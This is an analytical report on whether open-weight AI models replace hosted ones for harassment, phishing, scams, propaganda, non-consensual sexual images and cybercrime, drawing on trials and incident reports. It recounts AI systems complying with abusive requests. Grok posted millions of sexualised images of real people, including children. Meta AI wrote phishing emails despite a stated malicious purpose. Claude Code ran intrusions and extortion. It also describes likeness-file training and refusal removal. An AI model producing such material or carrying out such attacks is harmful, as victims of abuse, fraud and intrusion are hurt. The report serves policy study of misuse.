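Threatening messages give the strongest support to the view that refusals are futile, because any language model can write a few fluent sentences. Open-weight models are full substitutes for hosted ones in writing abuse, and very probably in writing phishing emails. It is less certain that they are for political persuasion in long conversations, where hosted models have performed best in experiments. Most of what harassers, fraudsters and propagandists do is not writing, since they also need accounts, audiences and money.

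### Abuse and hate speech

How much an insult hurts depends on who receives it, how many others arrive with it and what the sender knows about the target, so better prose adds little. The many small modified models that 10a Labs found write well enough for harassment, and they run on a laptop. Some still refuse occasionally, but the user can rephrase the request or download another model. Casper and colleagues found that filtering toxic content out of the training data gives no durable protection either.

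A Chinese campaign against dissidents shows that writing is only a small part of organised harassment. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. The operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of one dissident, Jie Lijian. They provoked another, Hui Bo, with abusive replies, filed thousands of complaints about Hui's answers, and set up dozens of lookalike accounts to make the real one harder to find in search results. They also claimed to be behind a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI found online activity that matched several of these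 claims, but could not always link it to the operators.

A hosted model's refusal would have changed almost nothing here. It might do slightly more against someone who is briefly angry and has no other model available. But that person can write the insult without help, so the refusal prevents little harm even if nobody switches to another model.

### Phishing emails

Phishing tricks people into clicking a link or giving away a password, and researchers have tested AI-written phishing on real recipients. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best hosted model, with emails that people wrote using a method called the V-Triad. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a later trial in which AI also researched each target. The table gives the share of recipients who clicked.

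| Who wrote the email | 2023 trial | 2024 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Control emails | 19–28% | 12% |
| People | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

The columns come from different groups of people, so results are best compared within each column. In 2023, GPT-4 beat the control emails but fell far short of the human method. A year later, AI alone matched human experts, and human help added only two points. The automated research found accurate and useful information on 88% of the targets.

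The third trial included chatbots from developers that publish weights. For *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, Reuters and Harvard researcher Fred Heiding tested nine emails written by five chatbots. According to *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), the recipients were 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, who each got one to three emails. About 11% of them clicked. Two emails by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude got clicks, while those by ChatGPT and DeepSeek got none.

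Meta and DeepSeek both published the weights of their main models at the time. Meta AI's emails drew clicks and DeepSeek's did not, but this does not show that DeepSeek writes worse phishing emails. Carrier Management (2025), which carried the Reuters report, notes that the results do not measure the chatbots' relative ability to deceive. The samples are too small for that comparison. If an email reached 12 people and each had an 11% chance of clicking, it would draw no clicks about a quarter of the time.

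None of the three trials compared open models with hosted ones, so the case for substitution depends on how far open models lag behind. AI had caught up with human experts at writing these emails by the end of 2024. Open-weight models generally lag hosted ones by three to six months, so those of late 2026 are well past the hosted models of 2024. There is also little sign that even better writing would get many more clicks, given how little human experts added. An open model is very probably a full substitute for a hosted one in writing the email itself.

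Refusals were a weak barrier even before that. Meta AI wrote one of the emails in the seniors' trial without refusing or giving a warning, although the researchers had stated a malicious purpose in the request. All five chatbots eventually produced usable emails.

Getting someone to click a link is also only one step in a theft. The volunteers who clicked landed on a page explaining the study. A criminal would need a convincing fake site, a way past spam filters and an account to receive the money, none of which a language model's text supplies.

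### Scams that run for weeks

Romance and investment scams need more writing than phishing, because the scammer has to keep a conversation going. OpenAI's February report describes one such scam, which the company traced to Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service and paid to show them to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, automated replies and people using ChatGPT continued the conversation, and a "mentor" pressed each man to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers' notes suggest that they targeted hundreds of people at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures.

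A second Cambodian group posed as law firms that recover money for fraud victims. It mostly asked ChatGPT for translations, often into American English or a lawyer's style. Open-weight models translate well, and such requests would rarely give a hosted model reason to refuse.

The scammers revealed far more in their office work. The dating group asked ChatGPT to analyse its accounts, track the performance of its departments and write daily reports with a "kill" value for each victim, the sum it hoped to extract at the end. Some users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The history of the ChatGPT accounts plainly revealed the fraud, although a single message would not have.

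OpenAI thinks the way scammers reach people plays a large part in whether they succeed, however much AI they use. The group behind the dating scam seems to have reached people mostly through paid advertisements. It would have avoided being banned if it had used an open-weight model, but it would still have had to buy the advertisements.

### What happened when small open models were trained to persuade

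Political persuasion is a harder test for open models, because there is no obvious level at which a persuader is good enough. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, later published in *Science*. In them, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which had instructions to win them over to a set position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

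Larger models were more persuasive. With the same conversational training, each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.8 points. Size alone would give hosted models a lasting advantage over anything a person could run at home.

The researchers then tried to make two open-weight Llama models more persuasive, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect. They succeeded with a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies, which they trained on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. At each turn the Llama model wrote at least 12 replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

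This method added 2.3 points on average across the two sizes. The smaller model, which fits on a laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger hosted model. Hosted models gained only about 0.6 points from the same method, so the gap between open-weight and hosted models narrowed. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with modest computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards of the largest hosted models.

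The conclusion is reasonable, but the winning system was not fully open. Its reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. A propagandist who wanted to avoid hosted models would need to train an open-weight model to do the scoring. That may well work, but the researchers did not test it. The propagandist would also need tens of thousands of conversations with people, with their opinions measured before and after each one, and such data are much harder to get than a model.

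Researchers can keep this training data scarce without relying on models to refuse requests. In later work, the AI Security Institute published measurements and 24 example conversations but withheld the other transcripts because they often contain personal data and someone could use them to train persuasive models.

### The strongest persuaders were hosted

The later work is the best evidence that closed models have an advantage in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions on British policy by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

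In the final experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude Opus 4.6 had also performed most consistently in the earlier experiments.

Every AI persuader in these experiments was a hosted model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI. These models beat experts, but the experiments didn't test whether open-weight models would too. The researchers traced the AI's advantage to how much it wrote, which suggests that good open models would come close. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better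 than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and the claims' accuracy mattered less.

Open-weight models can produce claims in bulk too. At the speed Unsloth measured for GLM-5.2 on one desktop computer, a 294-word reply takes roughly 18 seconds, five times faster than a debater.

The best closed models may still persuade better than the best open ones. In the 2025 experiments, two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because of OpenAI's undisclosed training. The better one moved opinion by 11.8 points, nearly 3 more than the improved small Llama, though the figures come from different rounds. A fair guess is therefore that the best closed models led the best open ones by a few points in 2025. That gap may have shrunk since, because the open models of 2026 are much stronger than an 8-billion-parameter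 Llama, but neither set of experiments included them.

A lead of a few points would also matter less in practice than in an experiment. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a 3-point lead faded at the same rate, less than half a point would remain. The participants had also agreed to a paid study and typically talked with the AI for 14 minutes. Few people would do that with a stranger's political chatbot. Most propaganda consists of posts and articles, which persuade less than conversations do. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message it had written.

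### One campaign that switched and others that did not

At least one propaganda network, a Russian operation called CopyCop that runs fake news websites, has moved to open-weight models. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* describes how the network used language models to copy and slant articles from real news outlets in early 2024. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that by the following year the network had its own machines and was probably using two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, modified to remove refusals. Russia's military intelligence agency reportedly helped pay for the equipment.

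These small models were good enough, even though they were more than a year old. The network launched over 300 websites in 2025 and added new languages, including Turkish and Swahili. Recorded Future, a security company, still calls the network's impact significant, but attributes this to fake interviews, forged videos and the influencers who spread them. It considers the move to private models a marginal improvement that makes the network more resilient. The operators may have cared less about refusals than about losing access to a hosted service.

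Other operators kept using ChatGPT. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns whose accounts the company had banned. The first was Russian and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran a supposed research institute, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. The second was Iranian and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI blocks access from Russia.

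They took this trouble even though capable open-weight models were free to download. But models would not refuse most of what they asked for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the Russians mainly had ChatGPT write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material, although they did produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The Iranians used it to improve long articles, draft pitches to editors and write batches of comments. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that also used ChatGPT for their work reports.

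These cases show that some well-funded operators with strong reasons to hide had not switched to private models by late 2026. They can't show how many operators prefer hosted models, because OpenAI sees only the people who use its service, and its reports leave out campaigns that run entirely on private models.

### What the text did not supply

OpenAI rates campaigns on a six-point scale of impact, and few score above 2. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Russian campaign scored 5 and the Iranian one 4. Much of the impact of both came from things that a language model does not provide. The Russians hired people in Latin America who wrote most of the institute's material themselves, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. The operators' reports discussed wages, hiring and dismissals. A forged recording of a water company employee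 in Bolivia spread so widely that the government denied it.

The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The social media comments they generated in bulk drew few likes, views or replies. They used the same model for both, and the difference was that the articles reached the outlets' existing readers.

OpenAI's February report contains a clearer example. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets with one request, and six different accounts posted one each. The most popular tweet came from an account with more than 600,000 followers and was seen over 150,000 times, while the least popular came from an account with 827 followers and was seen 57 times.

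Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI does not solve a propagandist's main problem, which is distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). The later cases support his claim. It is even less clear that reaching people changes their minds. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) argues that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

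### Refusing, detecting and banning

A hosted service can refuse a request, detect what a user is doing, and ban the account. Good open-weight substitutes affect each of these measures differently, and one Chinese case involved all three. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

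The refusal therefore did not stop the campaign. It may have lowered the quality of the operators' work, but their plan stayed almost the same, and five of its six themes appeared in the report. The campaign failed to find an audience. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the user said that social media platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. Those removals probably hurt the campaign more than the refusal did.

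Detection was more useful than the refusal. The user pasted in a report containing the campaign's hashtags, which led OpenAI's investigators to its posts on several platforms and to links with earlier attacks on dissidents. The investigators learned this because the user still had an account and came back after the refusal. In October 2026 the information again came from the operators' own documents, and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that these revealed information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

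Open-weight substitutes reduce the value of detection only when people switch to them, and many had not. Even after a switch, investigators keep some evidence. After CopyCop left hosted services, Recorded Future tracked it by following shared servers and batches of newly registered websites. It could see what the network published, but not the internal reports on wages and plans that ChatGPT users had handed to OpenAI.

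Bans are the weakest of the three against a determined group. A banned user can open a new account or switch to an open model. OpenAI (2025) found an operation using its models again a year after first reporting it, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists another as "recidivist". Bans can also come late. The Iranian articles began appearing in July 2025, 15 months before OpenAI announced that it had acted. A ban also doesn't remove articles already in print or close a front organisation.

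Publishing the findings can do more lasting harm to a campaign than the ban. An operator can replace a text generator in an afternoon, but a research institute with local staff takes months to build and becomes much less useful once people know who controls it. OpenAI named the Social Research Center, as it had named another institute six weeks earlier in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). It did not name the outlets that had printed the Iranian articles, so their readers could not tell from the report which ones to distrust.

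Watching a suspicious user for a while can yield more evidence than refusing or banning them immediately, but scam victims can lose more money in the meantime. The Cambodian dating scammers' reports listed each target by name with the amount they still meant to take. This information helps a victim only if someone passes it on before the last payment.

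## Sexual images made without consent

A fake nude picture of a real person does harm as soon as other people see it, whereas a phishing email does harm only if someone acts on it, so the model contributes far more of the harm than it does in a scam. Free open-weight models have been full substitutes for hosted ones at making such pictures since about 2022, well before any open model could do serious hacking. Refusals by hosted models still seem to matter, because in the winter of 2025–26 Grok, a popular hosted chatbot, altered photographs of real people on request and posted millions of sexualised images within days.

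### Why open models were good enough so early

Free tools for making these images existed before hosted image generators. In December 2017, Reddit users made fake nudes of famous women with a face-swapping model (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). Such programs took skill to use and gave uneven results. Users needed much less skill after 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates realistic images from written descriptions.

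An image model is far smaller than a leading language model. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that a widely used version of Stable Diffusion needs 8 gigabytes of graphics card memory, which many gaming computers have. The smallest compressed copy of GLM-5.3 needs 217 gigabytes. Open video models need about 24 gigabytes, which is still too much for many users.

Refusals don't prevent this use either. Hosted image services block sexual pictures of real people mainly with filters outside the model, and people who run a model at home don't have to use those filters. Wan's developers report that they removed sexual material from the open video model's training data, but Cui and colleagues note that users can restore the ability to generate it with further training.

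Hosted models offer almost no advantage over open-weight models to someone making these images. Their pictures may be better, but a picture only has to be recognisable to humiliate someone. Ding and colleagues point out that the crude face swaps of the 2010s already did severe harm.

The early open models drew specific people poorly, and users solved this with likeness files. These are made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones on photographs of one person. Anyone with the base model can load the resulting small file alongside it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a consumer machine could be enough. Celebrities were easier to depict this way because so many photographs of them are public. By early 2026, according to Cui and colleagues,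 newer methods needed only one photograph, and almost anyone can get one of a classmate or colleague.

### How many likeness files there are

Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four-fifths were LoRA files. Almost 2,400 of the models appeared in December 2024. The models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. Of about 2,000 likeness models that the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women.

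These figures count models of real people, not sexual images made with them. A fan can use such a model for an innocent portrait, and only 14.5% of the models carried the tag "sexy". But Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, which gave uploaders reason to be discreet, so the tags probably understate how many models were meant for sexual images. The count also excludes models that people trained but never shared, which are the most likely to depict an acquaintance.

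Removing model files has worked poorly. Ding and colleagues report that after Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Cui and colleagues found an archive that keeps models after other sites delete them. Forum users had shared some of the archived models, and among those whose makers described them as sexual, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available.

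### The tools behind AI-made child abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British hotline that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source systems as "the tool of choice" for offenders who make these images with AI. Casper and colleagues also call modified open-weight image models the most common tools for this crime.

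The Internet Watch Foundation identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says the spread of open video models may have contributed to the increase. The totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. Analysts never see much of the material because offenders keep it on their own devices or exchange it through encrypted networks.

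This trade also includes likeness files. In December 2025, the analysts examined one dark web forum that offered 202 models, some of which reproduced identified victims of past abuse. A survivor who is now an adult can therefore appear in new images of abuse that never happened.

These offenders say they avoid hosted models because a company could keep records and trace them. The analysts saw them warn one another against hosted tools, including Grok's image generator, and some forums ban members who try to use such tools. Most of this group would probably avoid a hosted model even if it complied with every request, because monitoring deters them far more than refusals do.

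### Many people who want the images cannot make them

Cui and colleagues collected 41 days of posts, starting on 27 January 2026, from a board on the anonymous site 4chan where people ask strangers for fake nudes. They identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos and used a commercial detector to guess which model had made each one. The detector attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and two-thirds of the videos to Wan, so open models appear to account for much of the production here as well.

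Few users produce the material. 61 accounts with recognisable names posted a fifth of it, and some advertised paid work elsewhere. Other users mostly made requests. The researchers counted 16,876 requests and found a matching reply to 22.6%. The true reply rate is probably higher, because they matched replies by face recognition, which fails on unclear faces.

Three-quarters of the requests concerned people who were not celebrities. Earlier studies found that nearly all targets were celebrities, but they covered sites that allowed only celebrity targets or favoured them, so part of the apparent shift comes from studying a different kind of site. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) supports the newer finding with a separate reading of 1,000 opening posts from the same board, in which posters often described the victims as girlfriends,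 wives, coworkers or classmates.

The requesters could have downloaded the software for free, but they posted a photograph on a public board and hoped that a stranger would help. They are not typical of everyone who wants such images, because people who can make them have no need to ask. Still, many people who want an open model's output find it too much trouble to run the model themselves.

### Millions of images in nine days

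Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. Users could send it a photograph with an instruction, and it would post the altered picture publicly, often in the replies to the original. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress women and children, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

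In the nine days that followed, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). One of the two main estimates of how many were sexualised comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse. The Independent gives the total from which the Center drew its sample.

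| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All images posted | over 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1–7 January | random sample of 20,000 |
| People counted | women | men, women and children |
| Share sexualised | at least 41% | about 65% |
| Estimated total | at least 1.8 million | about 3 million |

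The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and people then checked a selection. The Center counted an image if the person was in a sexual position, wore revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or had fluid on them that was meant to look sexual. Because this definition is broad, the Center's total of 3 million includes many images without nudity. Neither the newspaper nor the Center checked for consent, so both totals may include some images that people requested of themselves.

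The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated that there were more than 23,000 in all. With so few in the sample, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts the Center's estimate for all sexualised images into a rate of 190 a minute.

Even the lower estimate for Grok comes to 200,000 images a day. The 4chan board averaged fewer than 600 items a day a few weeks later. MrDeepfakes, for years the best-known site for such material, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Comparing these counts exaggerates the difference in harm, since an explicit video is usually worse than a picture of someone in a bikini. The counts also leave out anything people made at home and didn't share. But no known venue that relied on open models had come near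 Grok's volume.

### What changed after the restrictions

Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell sharply after X limited image creation on the network to paying users on 8 January. The next week X announced that its Grok account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing for anyone. The account then ignored most requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

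xAI's limits on Grok images applied only to X. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made pictures without a subscription. Later in January, nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another, in many cases telling it that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 in a second round about two weeks later, according to the Reuters report carried by the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In 17 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that they would use the picture to degrade the person.

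OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts every time. Ding and colleagues also cite a WIRED investigation that found people were still able to use ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis. Even so, the test shows that a company could offer image editing to the public and refuse most of these requests.

Ajder, an expert, told Fortune (2026) that a paywall would not stop the images because anyone could buy a month's subscription. Ajder was right about the images that people could still make in the app, but underestimated how many users would not pay even a small price or would not link a payment card to what they were doing.

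### What the Grok episode can and cannot show

Grok added a great many sexualised pictures of real people, which suggests that open models had not already served everyone who wanted them. Its users needed no extra software, graphics card or knowledge of likeness files. They typed a sentence into an app already on their phones, and many of them would surely never have installed an image model.

Grok also posted the images it made in public conversations on X, where the women pictured and their followers could see them. Someone who makes an image at home must still find an audience and post it from an account that the platform can ban. A refusal by Grok would have prevented the distribution as well as the image.

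Nobody knows how many of the images would have appeared if the feature had refused such requests, because no second network ran it with refusals at the same time. Musk's post and the news coverage drew in people who might have lost interest by February whatever X did. The first sharp fall followed a payment requirement, not a refusal, so it mostly shows the effect of a small obstacle.

The counts also don't show where people went, because they cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. They cannot distinguish a user who moved to the Grok app, a commercial undressing site or a model run at home from one who gave up. The 4chan study cannot show this either, because it began after the restrictions and has no earlier period for comparison. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, conclude more generally that such harms are well documented but that systematic data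 on how common they are remain limited.

Some users preferred to keep using a hosted model. Ding and colleagues describe a Telegram channel with thousands of members devoted to getting around Grok's limits, even though an open-weight model would not have refused them.

The best evidence of people moving elsewhere comes from the closure of the website MrDeepfakes on 5 May 2025. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked three other sites for 23 weeks. They estimated what would have happened without the closure by using a weighted mix of each site's other pornographic sections that had matched the deepfake section's earlier activity. One site received about 737 more deepfake posts a week than estimated. Another, a 4chan board, received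 about 3,300 more posts of all kinds a week, most of them probably requests for fake nudes.

The increase on the first site began before the closure, and the 4chan comparison included too few other boards to reach conventional statistical significance. Displaced MrDeepfakes uploaders alone are also unlikely to have produced increases of this size, since the site had collected 48,734 posts in seven years, or about 134 a week. Demand was probably growing as well.

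The study suggests that committed users carry on after losing a venue, and that a refusal would stop few of them. A refusal is more likely to stop someone who asked Grok for a bikini picture as a joke. Because open models make these images about as well as hosted ones, a refusal prevents harm almost only when the person doesn't switch to an open model. The Grok episode suggests that many people wouldn't switch, but it doesn't show what share.

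### Nudify apps and the European ban

People who can't run a model themselves can pay a nudify app or website to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude image. Cui and colleagues report prices as low as six cents an image. The apps probably use open-weight models, since the large hosted services forbid this use and can cut off customers for it. But the operators do not disclose which models they run, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has identified the models.

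Nudify apps remove much of the difficulty that keeps casual users away from open models. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of these apps, and 11 boys had made or shared the pictures. A refusal by ChatGPT does little to stop a boy who has seen an advertisement for such an app.

The reach of undressing apps is large but hard to measure. A 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project, cited by Ding and colleagues, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs, with 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue between them. These totals include people who downloaded the apps for other purposes. The Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, puts the market for undressing apps at more than $36 million.

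Nudify apps and websites need other companies to operate, unlike a model on a home computer. Of the 85 nudify websites the Indicator examined, 62 relied on Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and 53 let users sign in through Google. MrDeepfakes closed after a service provider dropped it. Apple and Google removed dozens of nudify apps from their stores after press coverage.

American law has made little use of this dependence. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed, only five explicitly regulate technology companies, while most of the others punish individuals who make or share the images. In May 2026, Minnesota went further and prohibited websites and apps from offering nudification.

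The European Union has taken a similar step across its whole market, with a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording, which prohibits selling, operating or using an AI system that generates realistic material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

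The ban also covers general-purpose services. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers must build in adequate safeguards against such material, such as abuse detection. This makes refusal a legal duty rather than a company's choice. But the ban's wording is narrower than the definitions used in the Grok estimates. A picture of a woman in a bikini shows neither intimate parts nor explicit activity, so much of what Grok posted in January would probably fall outside the ban on images of adults.

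It is less clear what the ban requires of someone who publishes only a model's weights, since abuse detection works only on a service the provider controls. The ban on use also doesn't apply to a private person who runs a model at home, because the AI Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use. The ban therefore mainly affects businesses such as the nudify apps, which are easy to find because they advertise, take payments and appear in search results.

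## Malware scripts and routine cybercrime

Most computer crime uses methods that security staff have known for years. Criminals write short programs called scripts to search the internet for machines that lack the latest security fixes. They steal passwords and payment details with programs called infostealers. They assemble ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, from code that other criminals have already written. By late 2026 open-weight models were good enough for nearly all of this work, and both criminals and state-backed hackers used them. Some also kept using hosted models, even though the developers could monitor their use and ban them.

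Finding unknown software flaws and building attacks on them is a separate and much harder task, and hosted models kept a clearer lead in it.

### Single steps and long chains

Criminals could buy malware or copy it from the internet long before language models could write code, so a model mostly helps them by saving time and reducing the skill they need. Even a model that often gets a script wrong on the first attempt is useful, because the user can run the script immediately, see whether it fails and ask for a correction.

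Open models reached this standard early. In January 2025, just after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the security company Palo Alto Networks found it fairly easy to get DeepSeek's help with code for stealing data, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025). Another firm, Enkrypt AI, found R1 four times more likely than OpenAI's o1 to write malware and other insecure code. That figure is weak evidence of skill, because it combines willingness to write malware with a tendency to write sloppy code. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* states that people without technical expertise can get working ransomware from DeepSeek. It also cites the security company Check Point, which confirmed that criminal networks were using DeepSeek to make infostealers.

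Much of the resulting malware may be poor. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security says that many AI-written attacks and malicious programs found in the wild "just aren't that good right now", and that criminals can't yet use AI to expand their operations as much as they want to. This is compatible with the CSIS claim, since a program that works on its author's computer can still fail against a victim's security software.

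Carrying out a whole intrusion is harder than writing a malicious script. The intruder has to find a target, get in, collect passwords, move to other machines, and copy the data out. An AI agent, which is a model that runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next, can attempt all of this, but its errors accumulate, so a model that is slightly worse at each step can be much worse at completing the attack. For example, if an attack takes 20 steps in a row and nobody corrects mistakes, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish about 36% of its attacks, while one that gets each step right 85% of the time would finish about 4%. These numbers are invented, and real agents can retry failed steps, which narrows the gap.

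A skilled person who checks each result also narrows the gap between weaker and stronger models by catching errors before they affect later steps. Beginners need the agent to complete the whole task alone, so they lose more than experienced hackers do by using a weaker model.

In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al.), agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, but even leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Open models were some months behind, and Saxe says users did not widely trust one with long workflows until GLM-5.2 came out in mid-2026. Before then, anyone who wanted an agent to run most of an intrusion had good reason to choose a hosted model.

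### What intruders did with Claude

Anthropic disclosed two such cases in 2025. In August it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and in some cases demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped choose which files to take and how much to demand.

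In November Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how they connected Claude Code to open-source security testing tools and let the agent run them itself. Claude mapped dozens of the victims' internet-facing services. Once inside, it collected keys and passwords, used them to move through a victim's cloud systems, and packaged tens of thousands of records. The hackers set the overall direction and controlled the final download.

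The methods were mostly ordinary. Anthropic counted 30 techniques, about as many as it found in dozens of accounts that it rated as medium-risk. The group stood out because it had built software that let the agent link those techniques without waiting for instructions. Since the testing tools were free and the linking software was the group's own, Claude was the only part that Anthropic could withhold. A sufficiently reliable open-weight agent could have replaced Claude, but probably none existed in 2025.

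Most hackers asked Claude for much less. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising malicious code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
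| Disabling or evading security software | 55% |
| Moving from one machine to others in a network | 6% |

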